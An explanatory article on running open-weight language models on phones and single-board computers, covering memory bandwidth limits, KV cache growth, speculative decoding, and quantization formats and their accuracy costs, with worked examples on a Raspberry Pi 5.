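# Running open-weight language models on phones and single-board computers: feasibility, speed, cost and oversight

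## What does it mean to run a language model on a small device?

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one fragment at a time, each a plausible continuation of all the text before it. Most people use language models through a service like ChatGPT, where the model runs in a data centre and the phone or laptop only sends the question and displays the reply. Running a trained model is called inference, as distinct from training it. In local inference, the user's own device stores the model and does all the arithmetic, so once the model is on the device, it can run without an internet connection.

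The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* gives four reasons to run a language model on a small device. Replies avoid the round trip to a server, which adds hundreds of milliseconds. Data that never leaves the device cannot leak from someone else's computer. The app's developer saves the cost of running servers, and the app works without network coverage. Data centres are still better for difficult reasoning and long conversations, but phones can increasingly handle formatting, summaries and simple questions.

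### One question in flight mode

For example, a user whose phone is in flight mode might type "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" into an app that contains a small model.

The model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which its developer set during training. The model's abilities in grammar, cooking or French history all depend on these numbers, since it has no separate database. A model with three billion weights is called a "3B" model.

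The model file sits in the phone's storage, and the app first has to load it into working memory, where the processor can read it quickly. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB. That is too much for most phones, because the operating system often leaves less than 4 GB free. Developers therefore store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 1.5 GB. Apple says that all the weights normally have to be loaded, but it has built one exception. Its largest on-device model keeps 20 billion weights in storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, depending on the request.

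Next the software splits the question into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Three English words make roughly four tokens, so the nine-word question about bread comes to about twelve. The app usually adds some standing instructions and markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends.

The model first processes the whole prompt in a phase called prefill. The processor can work on many prompt tokens at the same time, and it stores the intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again later. The user sees no output until prefill ends, and this wait is called the time to first token.

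The model then generates the answer in a phase called decode. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, displays it, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the steps must run in order. A 150-word answer takes about 200 steps. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The KV cache grows with every step, up to the limit set by the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

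Qualcomm, which makes the processors in many Android phones, explains in a post for developers that the speed of the prefill phase depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate, while the speed of the decode phase depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read the weights from memory. A figure in tokens per second therefore means little unless the phase is specified.

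During all this nothing has left the phone. No provider had the chance to log the question, or to block it.

### Open-weight, built-in and hosted models

An app like this one needs weights that somebody has published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on advanced AI, defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters are freely available to download and adapt. The term doesn't specify a licence. Google publishes its Gemma 4 models under the permissive Apache licence, whereas Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023 under terms that barred commercial use. In practice, a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later decides. *Beyond the Binary* adds that nobody can contain a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to get around its safeguards.

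A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and the user reaches it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can read the prompts, refuse some of them, replace the model or close an account. Many companies also host open-weight models, and they have the same control over their customers' use, even though those customers could have downloaded the same weights.

Phone makers offer something in between, a closed model that runs on the device. Google's is Gemini Nano, which was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026). Apple's current on-device models, from June 2026, are the 3B AFM 3 Core and the 20B AFM 3 Core Advanced, which stays mostly in storage. The maker chooses, installs and updates the model, and apps use it through the operating system. The phone's owner cannot retrain it or move it to another machine.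 The maker also decides which safeguards and server models accompany it. Apple, for example, uses separate guardrail models for different languages and runs its three larger models on servers, which a phone in flight mode cannot reach.

Open and closed models can be technically similar. Gemma 4 is the base of the newest built-in model, Gemini Nano 4, and Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, told developers that code written for Gemma 4 would automatically work on phones with Gemini Nano 4. Anyone can try Gemma 4 on any device with enough memory, though it may run slowly, whereas Gemini Nano 4 is limited to certain phones. In August 2026 Google listed seven that support it, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*. The related set of features, Gemini Intelligence, requires at least 12 GB of memory. Google has since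 extended those features to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27, as Thirumalai (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Intelligence*.

### The runtime, and where it came from

A model's weights need a program, called a runtime, to load and run them. The runtime puts the prompt into the format the model saw in training and splits the text into tokens. It then divides the arithmetic among the parts of the chip, manages the KV cache, picks each output token and turns the result back into text. llama.cpp is the best-known runtime for ordinary processors, and Ollama and LM Studio make this kind of software easier to use. Google has LiteRT-LM, Apple has MLX for its own chips, and ExecuTorch is a very small runtime (about 50 kilobytes) for mobile apps.

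Hobbyists started this field over a few days in March 2023. Meta had given researchers access to LLaMA, and someone soon posted an unofficial download link to the weights. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which ran the 7B version at 4 bits per weight in about 4 GB. Gerganov wrote in his notes that it was "hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly. The programmer Simon Willison had it working on his laptop that night, and wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) that he had expected to wait a few more years for this. Willison (2026) recalled that Meta's own code had required Nvidia hardware. On 12 March Artem Andreenko got the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi 4, at about 10 seconds per token. A day later Anish Thite had it running on a Pixel 6 phone, at 26 seconds per token. At those rates, a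 100-word answer takes about 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and nearly an hour on the phone.

Running a language model on a phone was once a stunt but is now a product feature. In July 2026 Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B, one of its small open models, for the AI processor in Pixel phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) lists offline trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart-home control among the model's uses. People also no longer have to wait for a volunteer to adapt new models. The Tech Outlook names llama.cpp, Ollama, MLX and LiteRT-LM among the many tools that supported Gemma 4 on the day of its release.

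The software is still less reliable than this suggests. In March 2026 Gerganov warned that different parties develop the many components between a user's request and the result, and that what people see is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". He was explaining why local models often disappoint as coding agents, but the point applies to other uses too. A bad answer from a local model may come from a wrongly formatted prompt rather than from the weights.

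### The hardware

Memory determines which models a device can hold, so it is the first column to look at. The power figures below are rough values for a busy device, and exact prices are from late 2026.

| Class | Working memory | Power when busy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (Raspberry Pi Pico, ESP32) | usually under 1 MB, sometimes a few MB more | under 1 W | about $5–15 |
| Single-board computer (Raspberry Pi 5) | 1–16 GB | 5–12 W | $45–385 |
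| Board with an AI accelerator | often 8 GB | 10–25 W | low hundreds of dollars |
| Phone | 4–16 GB | 3–10 W | about $100 to over $1,600 |
| *For comparison:* laptop | 8–32 GB | 15–60 W | several hundred to a few thousand dollars |
| *For comparison:* gaming graphics card | 4–32 GB of its own | 75–600 W, plus the PC | a few hundred to several thousand dollars |

A microcontroller is the chip inside a thermostat or a toy. The smallest model in Qualcomm's tests, Gemma 270M, has 270 million weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 135 MB, several hundred times what such a chip normally holds. Tom's Hardware's *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385* says makers now turn to the Pico and the ESP32 for small projects. These devices can't replace a Raspberry Pi for running a general-purpose language model, though they can pass a question on to a bigger machine.

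A single-board computer, such as the Raspberry Pi 5, is a complete computer on one circuit board. The Pi 5 used to be cheap at every memory size. The official price of the 8 GB version was $80 in November 2025 (Notebookcheck, 2026). By February it was $125, and the 4 GB version cost $85 (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026). In April Raspberry Pi raised these prices to $175 and $110 respectively, explaining that the type of memory on these boards had become seven times as expensive within a year. The 2 GB version has cost $77.50 since October (Upton, 2026, *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5*), and the 1 GB version remains at $45.

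The price rose most steeply for the 16 GB board, the version that suits language models best. Upton (2026), in *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*, put it at $385 from 2 November, more than three times its launch price. James (2026), in *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price*, traces the increase to the demand for memory from AI. The build-out of data centres has thus made the main alternative to them more expensive. Upton calls the situation temporary and advises customers to buy no more memory than they need, but people who want to run a language model have little room to cut back because the memory must hold the model's weights.

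A board with an AI accelerator has a processor that is fast at neural-network arithmetic. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a complete small computer, uses a graphics processor for this. The Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2 uses an NPU (neural processing unit), a chip built specifically for such arithmetic. The HAT+ 2 plugs into a Raspberry Pi 5, so the buyer pays for both boards.

An expensive phone has as much memory as the largest Raspberry Pi 5. Google's Pixel 11 starts at $899 with 12 GB, and the cheapest version with 16 GB costs $1,219, according to Android Authority. People often already own a phone for other reasons, so they don't need to buy hardware to run a model. But the model has to share memory with everything else on the phone, which runs on a battery in a sealed case with no fan.

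### How fast is fast enough?

People read at a fairly stable pace, so reading speed is a natural benchmark for decode speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. At four tokens to three words, that is between 5 and 6 tokens per second. Speech is slower, and *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) cites 140 to 180 words per minute as typical, or 3 to 4 tokens per second. Individuals differ a great deal, and the 94 Dutch speakers in that experiment had silent reading speeds from 129 to 878 words per minute. Qualcomm's rule of thumb for reading is 4 to 7 tokens per second.

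| Decode speed | Words per minute | Time for a 150-word answer | What it feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token/s | 45 | 3 min 20 s | Watching someone type |
| 5 tokens/s | 225 | 40 s | Text arrives about as fast as one reads, and faster than speech |
| 10 tokens/s | 450 | 20 s | Text runs ahead of most readers |
| 50 tokens/s | 2,250 | 4 s | The answer is complete before one has read the second line |

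Real machines fall all along this scale. *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* compares devices on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, at 4 bits per weight. Decoding on the main processor, a 2011 laptop reached 1.9 tokens per second, a 2018 laptop about 6 and a 2025 laptop about 10. The 2018 laptop reached 16.6 on its gaming graphics chip, which had just enough memory for the model at 4 GB. A 2022 Samsung phone reached 1.7, using a smaller version of the model, at about 3 bits per weight, to fit in its 8 GB of memory. These are one person's quick estimates with an old model, but they are enough to show that a 7B model was a poor match for a phone of that generation.

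This measure doesn't include the wait before the first word, while the model processes the prompt. With a prompt of 512 tokens, a little under 400 words, this step, called prefill, took about 2.5 seconds on the graphics chip, 14 seconds on the 2025 laptop and well over three minutes on the phone. The delay is easy to miss with a short question but noticeable when someone wants a long email summarised.

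Reading pace is also the wrong measure when nobody reads the tokens. Some models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before the answer, and 1,000 tokens of it at 10 tokens per second take 100 seconds. Every extra token per second also shortens the job for an agent that works through a task in many steps. A voice assistant needs less speed, because 4 tokens per second are usually enough to keep up with its speech once it has started talking.

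## What limits the speed?

While a small device decodes, its processor spends much of the time waiting for weights to arrive from working memory. It has to read nearly all of them again for every new token because it has almost no room to keep them. The four cores of the Pi 5 share 2 MB of fast memory, according to Raspberry Pi's product brief, while a 3B model at 4 bits per weight is about a thousand times larger.

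This puts a ceiling on decode speed:

**decode speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

In a short conversation with an ordinary model, the number of bytes read per token is roughly the size of the model file. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use this to calculate the maximum speed of an 8B model that takes up 4 GB. A flagship phone with a bandwidth of 77 GB/s can decode at most 19 tokens per second, and an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 3,350 GB/s, at most 838.

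### A worked example on the Raspberry Pi 5

The Raspberry Pi 5's memory makes 4,267 million transfers per second over two 16-bit channels, according to the blog Platform Fools (2026). Together the channels carry 4 bytes per transfer, which gives a bandwidth of 17.1 GB/s.

The files are slightly larger than the model names suggest. Llama 3.2 3B has 3.21 billion weights, and its most common "4-bit" format uses about 5 bits per weight, so the file is 2.02 GB, as listed on Hugging Face's download page, *Llama-3.2-3B-GGUF Model Files*. Ollama's registry lists Llama 3.1 8B at 4.9 GB in the same format and 4.7 GB in a simpler one.

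One user ran both models in Ollama on a Compute Module 5, which has the same processor as the Pi 5. The last column is the measured speed multiplied by the file size, which shows how fast the board was reading weights.

| Model | File size | Ceiling (decode) | Measured (decode) | Implied reading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.02 GB | 8.5 tokens/s | 4.58 tokens/s | 9.3 GB/s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 GB | 3.5 tokens/s | 1.93 tokens/s | 9.5 GB/s |

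The board read both models at nearly the same rate, although one is more than twice the size of the other. This is what one would expect if the number of bytes determines the speed. More memory lets a board hold a larger model, but it doesn't speed up a model that already fits. The 3B model ran at 4.58 tokens per second on a module with 4 GB and at 4.53 on one with 8 GB.

### Why the board reaches only half its ceiling

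The 17.1 GB/s is a theoretical maximum. In a memory test on the same Compute Module, the processor copied data at about 6 GB/s, which means 12 GB/s of reading and writing combined. At 12 GB/s, the ceiling for the 3B model falls from 8.5 to about 6 tokens per second. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 3.98 GB/s on a Pi 5, but that figure probably reflects the test program, because in the paper's own runs the board decoded 20 tokens per second with a model of about half a gigabyte, which requires about 10 GB/s.

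Arithmetic accounts for some of the rest. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. At 4 bits, a byte holds two weights, so decode needs about four operations per byte. A typical desktop or server processor can do about 20 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), so it has plenty of capacity to spare. The Pi 5 can do only about 9, by Bi and colleagues' theoretical figures, and it also has to unpack the compressed weights. Its arithmetic therefore adds noticeable time unless the runtime overlaps it perfectly with the reading.

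Other small devices also fall short of their theoretical bandwidth. *LazyWeights* (2026) reports that its software used 40 to 64% of the available bandwidth on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a phone chip with a theoretical 68 GB/s, the GPU alone could draw only 40 to 45 GB/s, while the GPU and NPU working at the same time drew about 60 GB/s.

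Fast hardware can fall even further short of its ceiling. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Josef Chen (2026) timed decode on four data-centre GPUs. With a 7B model, the L4, the slowest of the four, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100 reached only 27%. Each decode step consists of many small programs, and the CPU takes a little time to start each one. The H100's memory is so fast that these delays make up a large part of the total time. When Chen recorded the sequence of programs once and replayed it, the H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%.

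The same experiments show that speed depends heavily on the runtime. On the L4, one decode step took 62 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. Using 4-bit weights should have cut this to about 16 milliseconds. Chen tried three combinations of compression method and software, which took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds. A smaller file always reduces the memory the model needs, but it increases speed only if the software can read the compressed weights efficiently.

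All this assumes the model fits in working memory. If it doesn't, the device must fetch the missing part from storage for every token, and storage is far slower. *Budgeting Bytes* (2026) measured the built-in storage of a single-board computer with an RK3588 chip at 277 MB/s for long continuous reads and 42 MB/s for small scattered ones. Even at the faster rate, a model that is 500 MB too large for memory takes an extra 1.8 seconds per token, so a slightly smaller model that fits will be much faster.

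### Prefill and the meaning of TOPS

Prefill also has to read the weights, but it uses each of them many times. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the processor can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to all 100 tokens before it fetches the next. Four operations per byte become 400, which is more than any of these processors can do in the time it takes to read a byte. The memory now keeps up easily, and arithmetic sets the limit:

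**prefill speed ≤ operations per second ÷ (2 × number of weights)**

In mathematical terms, prefill multiplies matrices by matrices, while decode multiplies matrices by a single vector.

Chip makers advertise their AI processors in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. This number is relevant to prefill but almost irrelevant to decode. The Hailo-10H, the NPU on the Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2, is rated at 40 TOPS. At two operations per weight for each token, that would be enough for a 1.5B model to process over 13,000 tokens per second. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured 6.9 tokens per second in decode, which they attribute mainly to the bandwidth of the module's own memory. Prefill took 1.29 seconds for a prompt of about 270 tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per second. That is about 30 times as fast as decode, but still a small fraction of what the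 rating implies.

A chip with faster arithmetic can still be slower at writing answers. In tests by Bi and colleagues, the Jetson Orin Nano Super did 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as Apple's M1 Pro, a laptop chip from 2021, but it has half the memory bandwidth. With Qwen2.5 1.5B at 8 bits per weight and short prompts, the two were almost level in prefill, at 1,203 and 1,349 tokens per second, but the M1 Pro was two and a half times as fast in decode, at 63 tokens per second against 25.

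The pattern also holds within one device, where the processors share memory. *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Llama 2 7B on a Xiaomi tablet. Moving the model from the main processor to the GPU raised prefill from 5.9 to 46 tokens per second, but decode only from 4.1 to 7.3.

Even for prefill, a high rating helps only if the software can use the hardware. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) reports that llama.cpp processed prompts more slowly with the NPU than without it on a 2023 flagship phone chip. The paper attributes this partly to NPU code that was not yet as well optimised as the code for the main processor.

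In tests by Bi and colleagues, even the small Qwen2.5 0.5B processed longer prompts at only 22 tokens per second on the Pi 5. At that rate, a user who enters a 750-word article, or about 1,000 tokens, waits about 45 seconds for the first word of the answer. The answer to a follow-up question starts sooner if the runtime has kept its results for the article in the KV cache.

### How long conversations use up memory and speed

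For every token in the conversation, each layer of the model stores a "key" and a "value" in the KV cache. These are lists of numbers that later tokens use to find and retrieve relevant information from earlier ones. Models divide this work among several "heads", each with its own short lists. The size of the cache follows from a simple multiplication:

**cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number**

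Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, and it normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value.

The cache affects speed as well as memory, because the processor has to read it along with the weights for every new token. The table applies the bandwidth rule to the 4.9 GB version of the model on a Pi 5.

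| Tokens in the conversation | Approximate words | KV cache | Weights plus cache | Ceiling (decode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | – | close to 0 | 4.9 GB | 3.5 tokens/s |
| 4,096 | 3,000 | 0.54 GB | 5.4 GB | 3.1 tokens/s |
| 32,768 | 25,000 | 4.3 GB | 9.2 GB | 1.9 tokens/s |
| 131,072 | 98,000 | 17.2 GB | 22.1 GB | 0.8 tokens/s, if it fitted |

With a context of 32,768 tokens, the model no longer fits on an 8 GB board, and with its full context window of 131,072 tokens, it doesn't fit on any Raspberry Pi. A model's advertised context window is therefore often much longer than a small device can support.

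Bi and colleagues measured this slowdown on a Pi 5. When the models wrote long outputs instead of short ones, the decode speed of Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 20 to 14 tokens per second, and that of Pythia 410M, an older model of similar size, fell from 26 to 9. Pythia stores separate keys and values for every head, whereas Qwen lets groups of heads share them (grouped-query attention). Sharing can save a lot of memory. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of Llama 2 7B takes 2.1 GB at 4,096 tokens, four times as much as that of the newer and larger Llama 3 8B.

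Some runtimes reserve memory before the conversation begins. Xiao and colleagues observed that llama.cpp reserves a fixed block when it starts, so a long context window takes up memory even when the user asks one short question. The block includes working space as well as the cache. For a packaged version of Llama 3.2 3B, Hugging Face's *LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct* lists a requirement of 3.4 GB on top of the weights with a window of 8,192 tokens, and 16.4 GB with the maximum of 131,072. A user who runs out of memory can often solve the problem by choosing a shorter window.

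### Getting more tokens from each read

Since reading the weights takes most of the time, a device can decode faster if it reads less for each token or produces more tokens from each read. The most common way to read less is to store the weights with fewer bits. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce reading, because they skip most of their weights for each token. Speculative decoding and batching use each read for several tokens.

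In a **mixture-of-experts model**, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 23 GB, and the processor reads about 6.5 GB of that per token. With a memory bandwidth of 77 GB/s, its ceiling would be 12 tokens per second, compared with 3 for an ordinary model of the same total size.

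The device still has to store all 23 GB, because the next token may need different experts. The design therefore suits devices with a lot of slow memory, but phones and single-board computers tend to be short of both capacity and bandwidth. A device can leave some experts in storage and load them when the router picks them, but this is slow. *Budgeting Bytes* measured 230 MB/s on the RK3588 board when reading blocks the size of its small experts. At that speed, loading 100 MB of experts for a token takes more than 0.4 seconds. Apple's 20B on-device model selects its active weights according to the request, so it can avoid most of this delay if the selection stays the same throughout an answer.

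**Speculative decoding** uses a small model to draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The check works like a very short prefill. The large model reads its weights once and works out, for each position, whether it would have generated the drafted token itself. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. With the right acceptance rule, the quality of the answer doesn't suffer, because the large model has accepted or generated every token in it.

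Suppose Llama 3.2 1B, at about 0.76 GB, drafts four tokens at a time for the 4.9 GB Llama 3.1 8B. If the large model has a 70% chance of accepting each drafted token, a round produces on average 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ ≈ 2.8 tokens. The device reads 4.9 + 4 × 0.76 ≈ 7.9 GB in that round, whereas it would read 13.6 GB to produce the same number of tokens with the large model alone, so decoding could be up to 1.7 times as fast. At a 40% acceptance rate, a round produces only about 1.65 tokens and the gain disappears. The method therefore works best on predictable text, such as repetitive code.

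Speculative decoding also needs spare computing capacity, and a Raspberry Pi has very little. Checking a draft cannot be faster than prefill, and on the Pi 5 Qwen2.5 0.5B reached only 38 tokens per second in prefill against 20 in decode. Even a perfect draft that took no time to produce would slightly less than double the speed. The Jetson in the same study processed prompts almost 50 times as fast as it decoded, so it has far more to gain. On any device, the draft model takes up memory that could have held a longer conversation or a somewhat better main model.

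A server can batch requests, computing the next token for many users in one pass and reading the weights only once for the whole group. Jetson AI Lab's *Llama 3.2 3B* lists 52.6 tokens per second for a single request on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, and 240.7 in total for eight requests at once. Each of the eight users gets only about 30 tokens per second, but the machine produces more than four times as much text. The gain is less than eightfold partly because each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip must also read.

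Data centres benefit most from processing many conversations together, because their chips have the most spare computing capacity. The chips that Patel and Singh compare can do roughly 300 operations for each byte they read. With 16-bit weights, one conversation needs only about one operation per byte, which leaves nearly all of that capacity idle. A provider with enough customers can use it by running hundreds of conversations at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

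A phone usually handles one conversation at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so there is nothing to batch. Chen makes the same point about robots and other machines that serve a single user. Batching is possible when a family shares a home server or an agent works on several subtasks at once. A device can also generate several answers to the same question in parallel and keep the best one. But each extra conversation or answer needs memory for its own cache, and batching does not speed up a single answer.

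## How are models made small enough to fit?

At 16 bits per weight, even a 3B model is too large for most phones. To make models fit, developers can use fewer bits per weight, train models with fewer weights, or leave some weights in storage. Many models on small devices combine these methods. Quantization reduces the number of bits, in its basic form by rounding each weight. It is the most common method because anyone can apply it to a finished model.

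### Rounding a block of 32 weights

llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, splits the weights into blocks of 32 and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. The distance between neighbouring values, called the scale, differs from block to block. Here is an invented block, with the weights in thousandths, so that 12 stands for 0.012:

12, −36, 4, 27, −8, 51, −19, 33, −80, 6, −23, 18, 41, −2, −46, 9, 22, −13, 64, −31, 1, −57, 16, 38, −26, 7, −11, 29, −42, 3, −17, 24

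The source code of ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic, compresses such a block in four steps:

1. Find the weight furthest from zero, here −0.080.
2. Divide it by −8 to get the scale, here 0.010.
3. Divide every weight by the scale and round the result to a whole number from −8 to 7.
4. Store the scale in 16 bits and each whole number in 4 bits.

To use the block, the runtime multiplies each whole number by the scale. Six of the 32 weights come out like this:

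| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Rebuilt weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.080 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.064 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.060 | −0.004 |
| −0.036 | −3.6 | −4 | −0.040 | −0.004 |
| 0.027 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.030 | +0.003 |
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

Over the whole block, the average error is 0.0024, about a tenth of the average size of the weights (0.0255). Models still work surprisingly well with errors of this size, partly because each layer adds up thousands of products, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

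With fewer bits, the same procedure has fewer values to choose from, and each bit removed roughly doubles the error:

| Bits | Possible values | Scale | Average error | Error relative to average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.010 | 0.0024 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.020 | 0.0048 | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.0099 | 39% |

One unusually large weight can make the others in its block much less accurate. If the −0.080 were −0.800, the scale would be 0.100, and 28 of the other 31 weights would become zero. Small blocks limit this damage, but every block needs its own scale, which takes up space. In Q4_0, the 32 integers take 128 bits and the scale takes 16, so a block takes 144 bits, or 18 bytes, the size listed in Docs.rs' *Module quant_std*. This works out to **4.5 bits per weight**. A complete file averages slightly more because llama.cpp keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

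### Q4_K_M, GPTQ and AWQ

Q4_K_M, the format of the Llama files in the Raspberry Pi example above, uses larger blocks of 256 weights, each divided into eight groups of 32. Each group has a minimum as well as a scale, so its 16 values don't have to centre on zero. If a group's weights run from −0.02 to 0.08, for example, all 16 values can fall within that range. To save space, the format stores each group's scale and minimum in 6 bits each, as multiples of two 16-bit numbers shared by the whole block. The fields listed in Modular's *block_Q4_K* add up to 144 bytes per block, which is again 4.5 bits per weight. The "M" version also stores some of the more sensitive parts of the model in a 6-bit format, which brings the average for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.89 bits per weight, according to llama.cpp's *quantize* guide.

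GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing the integers, and both use sample text to determine which errors matter. GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output rather than the individual weights. It rounds the layer's weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose two inputs to a layer usually rise and fall together. If GPTQ has rounded the first input's weight up by 0.003, it can lower the second input's weight by about 0.003 before rounding it.

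AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights that multiply the largest inputs. It might double such a weight before rounding and halve the input to match. The product stays the same, but the rounding error has half the effect, as long as the doubled weight doesn't increase the scale of its block. llama.cpp offers something similar, an "importance matrix" made from sample text, and its documentation highly recommends using one.

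### Rounding after training or during it

All these methods quantize a finished model, which is called post-training quantization. The alternative is quantization-aware training, which accounts for rounding while the model is being trained. The training software keeps a precise copy of every weight but uses the rounded version to produce the output. When it calculates how to improve the model, it ignores the rounding and adjusts the precise copy. A weight at 2.4 steps is rounded to 2, but if training raises it to 2.6, it is rounded to 3. Training can therefore adjust some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others.

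Quantization-aware training needs to change relatively few of a model's weights. Sukthanker and Cameron at Microsoft compressed Alibaba's Qwen3 models to about 2 bits per weight (*ThinkBit*, 2026). In the 1.7B model, a long run of this training changed 6.4% of the stored integers, each by a single step.

At 2 bits, training makes a large difference. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compares the two approaches on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A 2-bit Qwen3 4B solved 78.3% of them after quantization-aware training, compared with 4.8% after GPTQ. At 3 bits, quantization-aware training raised the average score of Qwen3 0.6B on reasoning tests from 12.6% to 31.7%.

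Rounding a model to 4 bits loses little accuracy, so quantization-aware training has little to repair. In tests by the company PrismML, an ordinary 4-bit file of Qwen3.6 27B averaged 85.0 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for the 16-bit original. Quantization-aware training also needs far more computing power than rounding, so it is mostly done by model developers, while hobbyists can round a model themselves.

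### What 4, 3 and 2 bits cost in quality

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B in 13 llama.cpp formats on five tests, which cover school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Format | File size | Average of five tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
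| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 GB | 68.0 | 75.7 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 68.1 | 73.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

Q4_K_M, a 4-bit version, is less than a third of the size of the original model and scores almost as well. Differences of half a point mean little here, since one of the 5-bit versions scored higher than the original. The choice of format can matter as much as the number of bits. Q3_K_M matches the average score of the larger Q4_0, but Q3_K_S, which is also a 3-bit format, loses nine points in mathematics.

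Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, are more sensitive to quantization. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on six reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3 4B averaged 72.5 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it scored 71.6 with GPTQ and 73.2 with AWQ, but only 61.2 with plain rounding. At 3 bits it scored 67.1 with GPTQ and 45.7 with AWQ. The larger Qwen3 30B lost almost nothing with GPTQ at 3 bits. Each benchmark had 100 questions or fewer, so gaps of a point or two may be chance, but the 4B model's drop with AWQ at 3 bits is far too large to be explained that way.

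The compressed models also produced more text. With AWQ, Qwen3 4B's reasoning was on average 8% longer at 4 bits and 276% longer at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the bytes per token by about a quarter, but here it made the reasoning about three and a half times as long. By the bandwidth rule, the 3-bit version would take around two and a half times as long as the 4-bit version to reach an answer, and the answer would more often be wrong.

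How well a model works at 2 bits depends on its size and on whether it was trained with quantization. Sukthanker and Cameron compared their own compressed models with the smallest "2-bit" files they found on Hugging Face, which were made by rounding the weights of models that were already trained.

| Model | 16-bit original, MATH-500 | Trained at about 2 bits | Rounded to "2 bits" |
|---|---|---|---|
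| Qwen3 1.7B | 91.2 (3.44 GB) | 73.0 (0.52 GB) | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.9 (16.4 GB) | 92.2 (2.08 GB) | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 (29.5 GB) | 94.8 (3.74 GB) | 85.2 |

MATH-500 is too easy to show the full loss for the larger models. On AIME, a harder competition, the trained 8B model's score fell from 71.2 to 46.9 and the 14B's from 73.6 to 57.7. Files labeled "2-bit" also often average more than 2 bits per weight, because they keep sensitive parts at higher precision. For Qwen3 1.7B, one publisher's 2-bit files average between 2.8 and 3.6 bits per weight.

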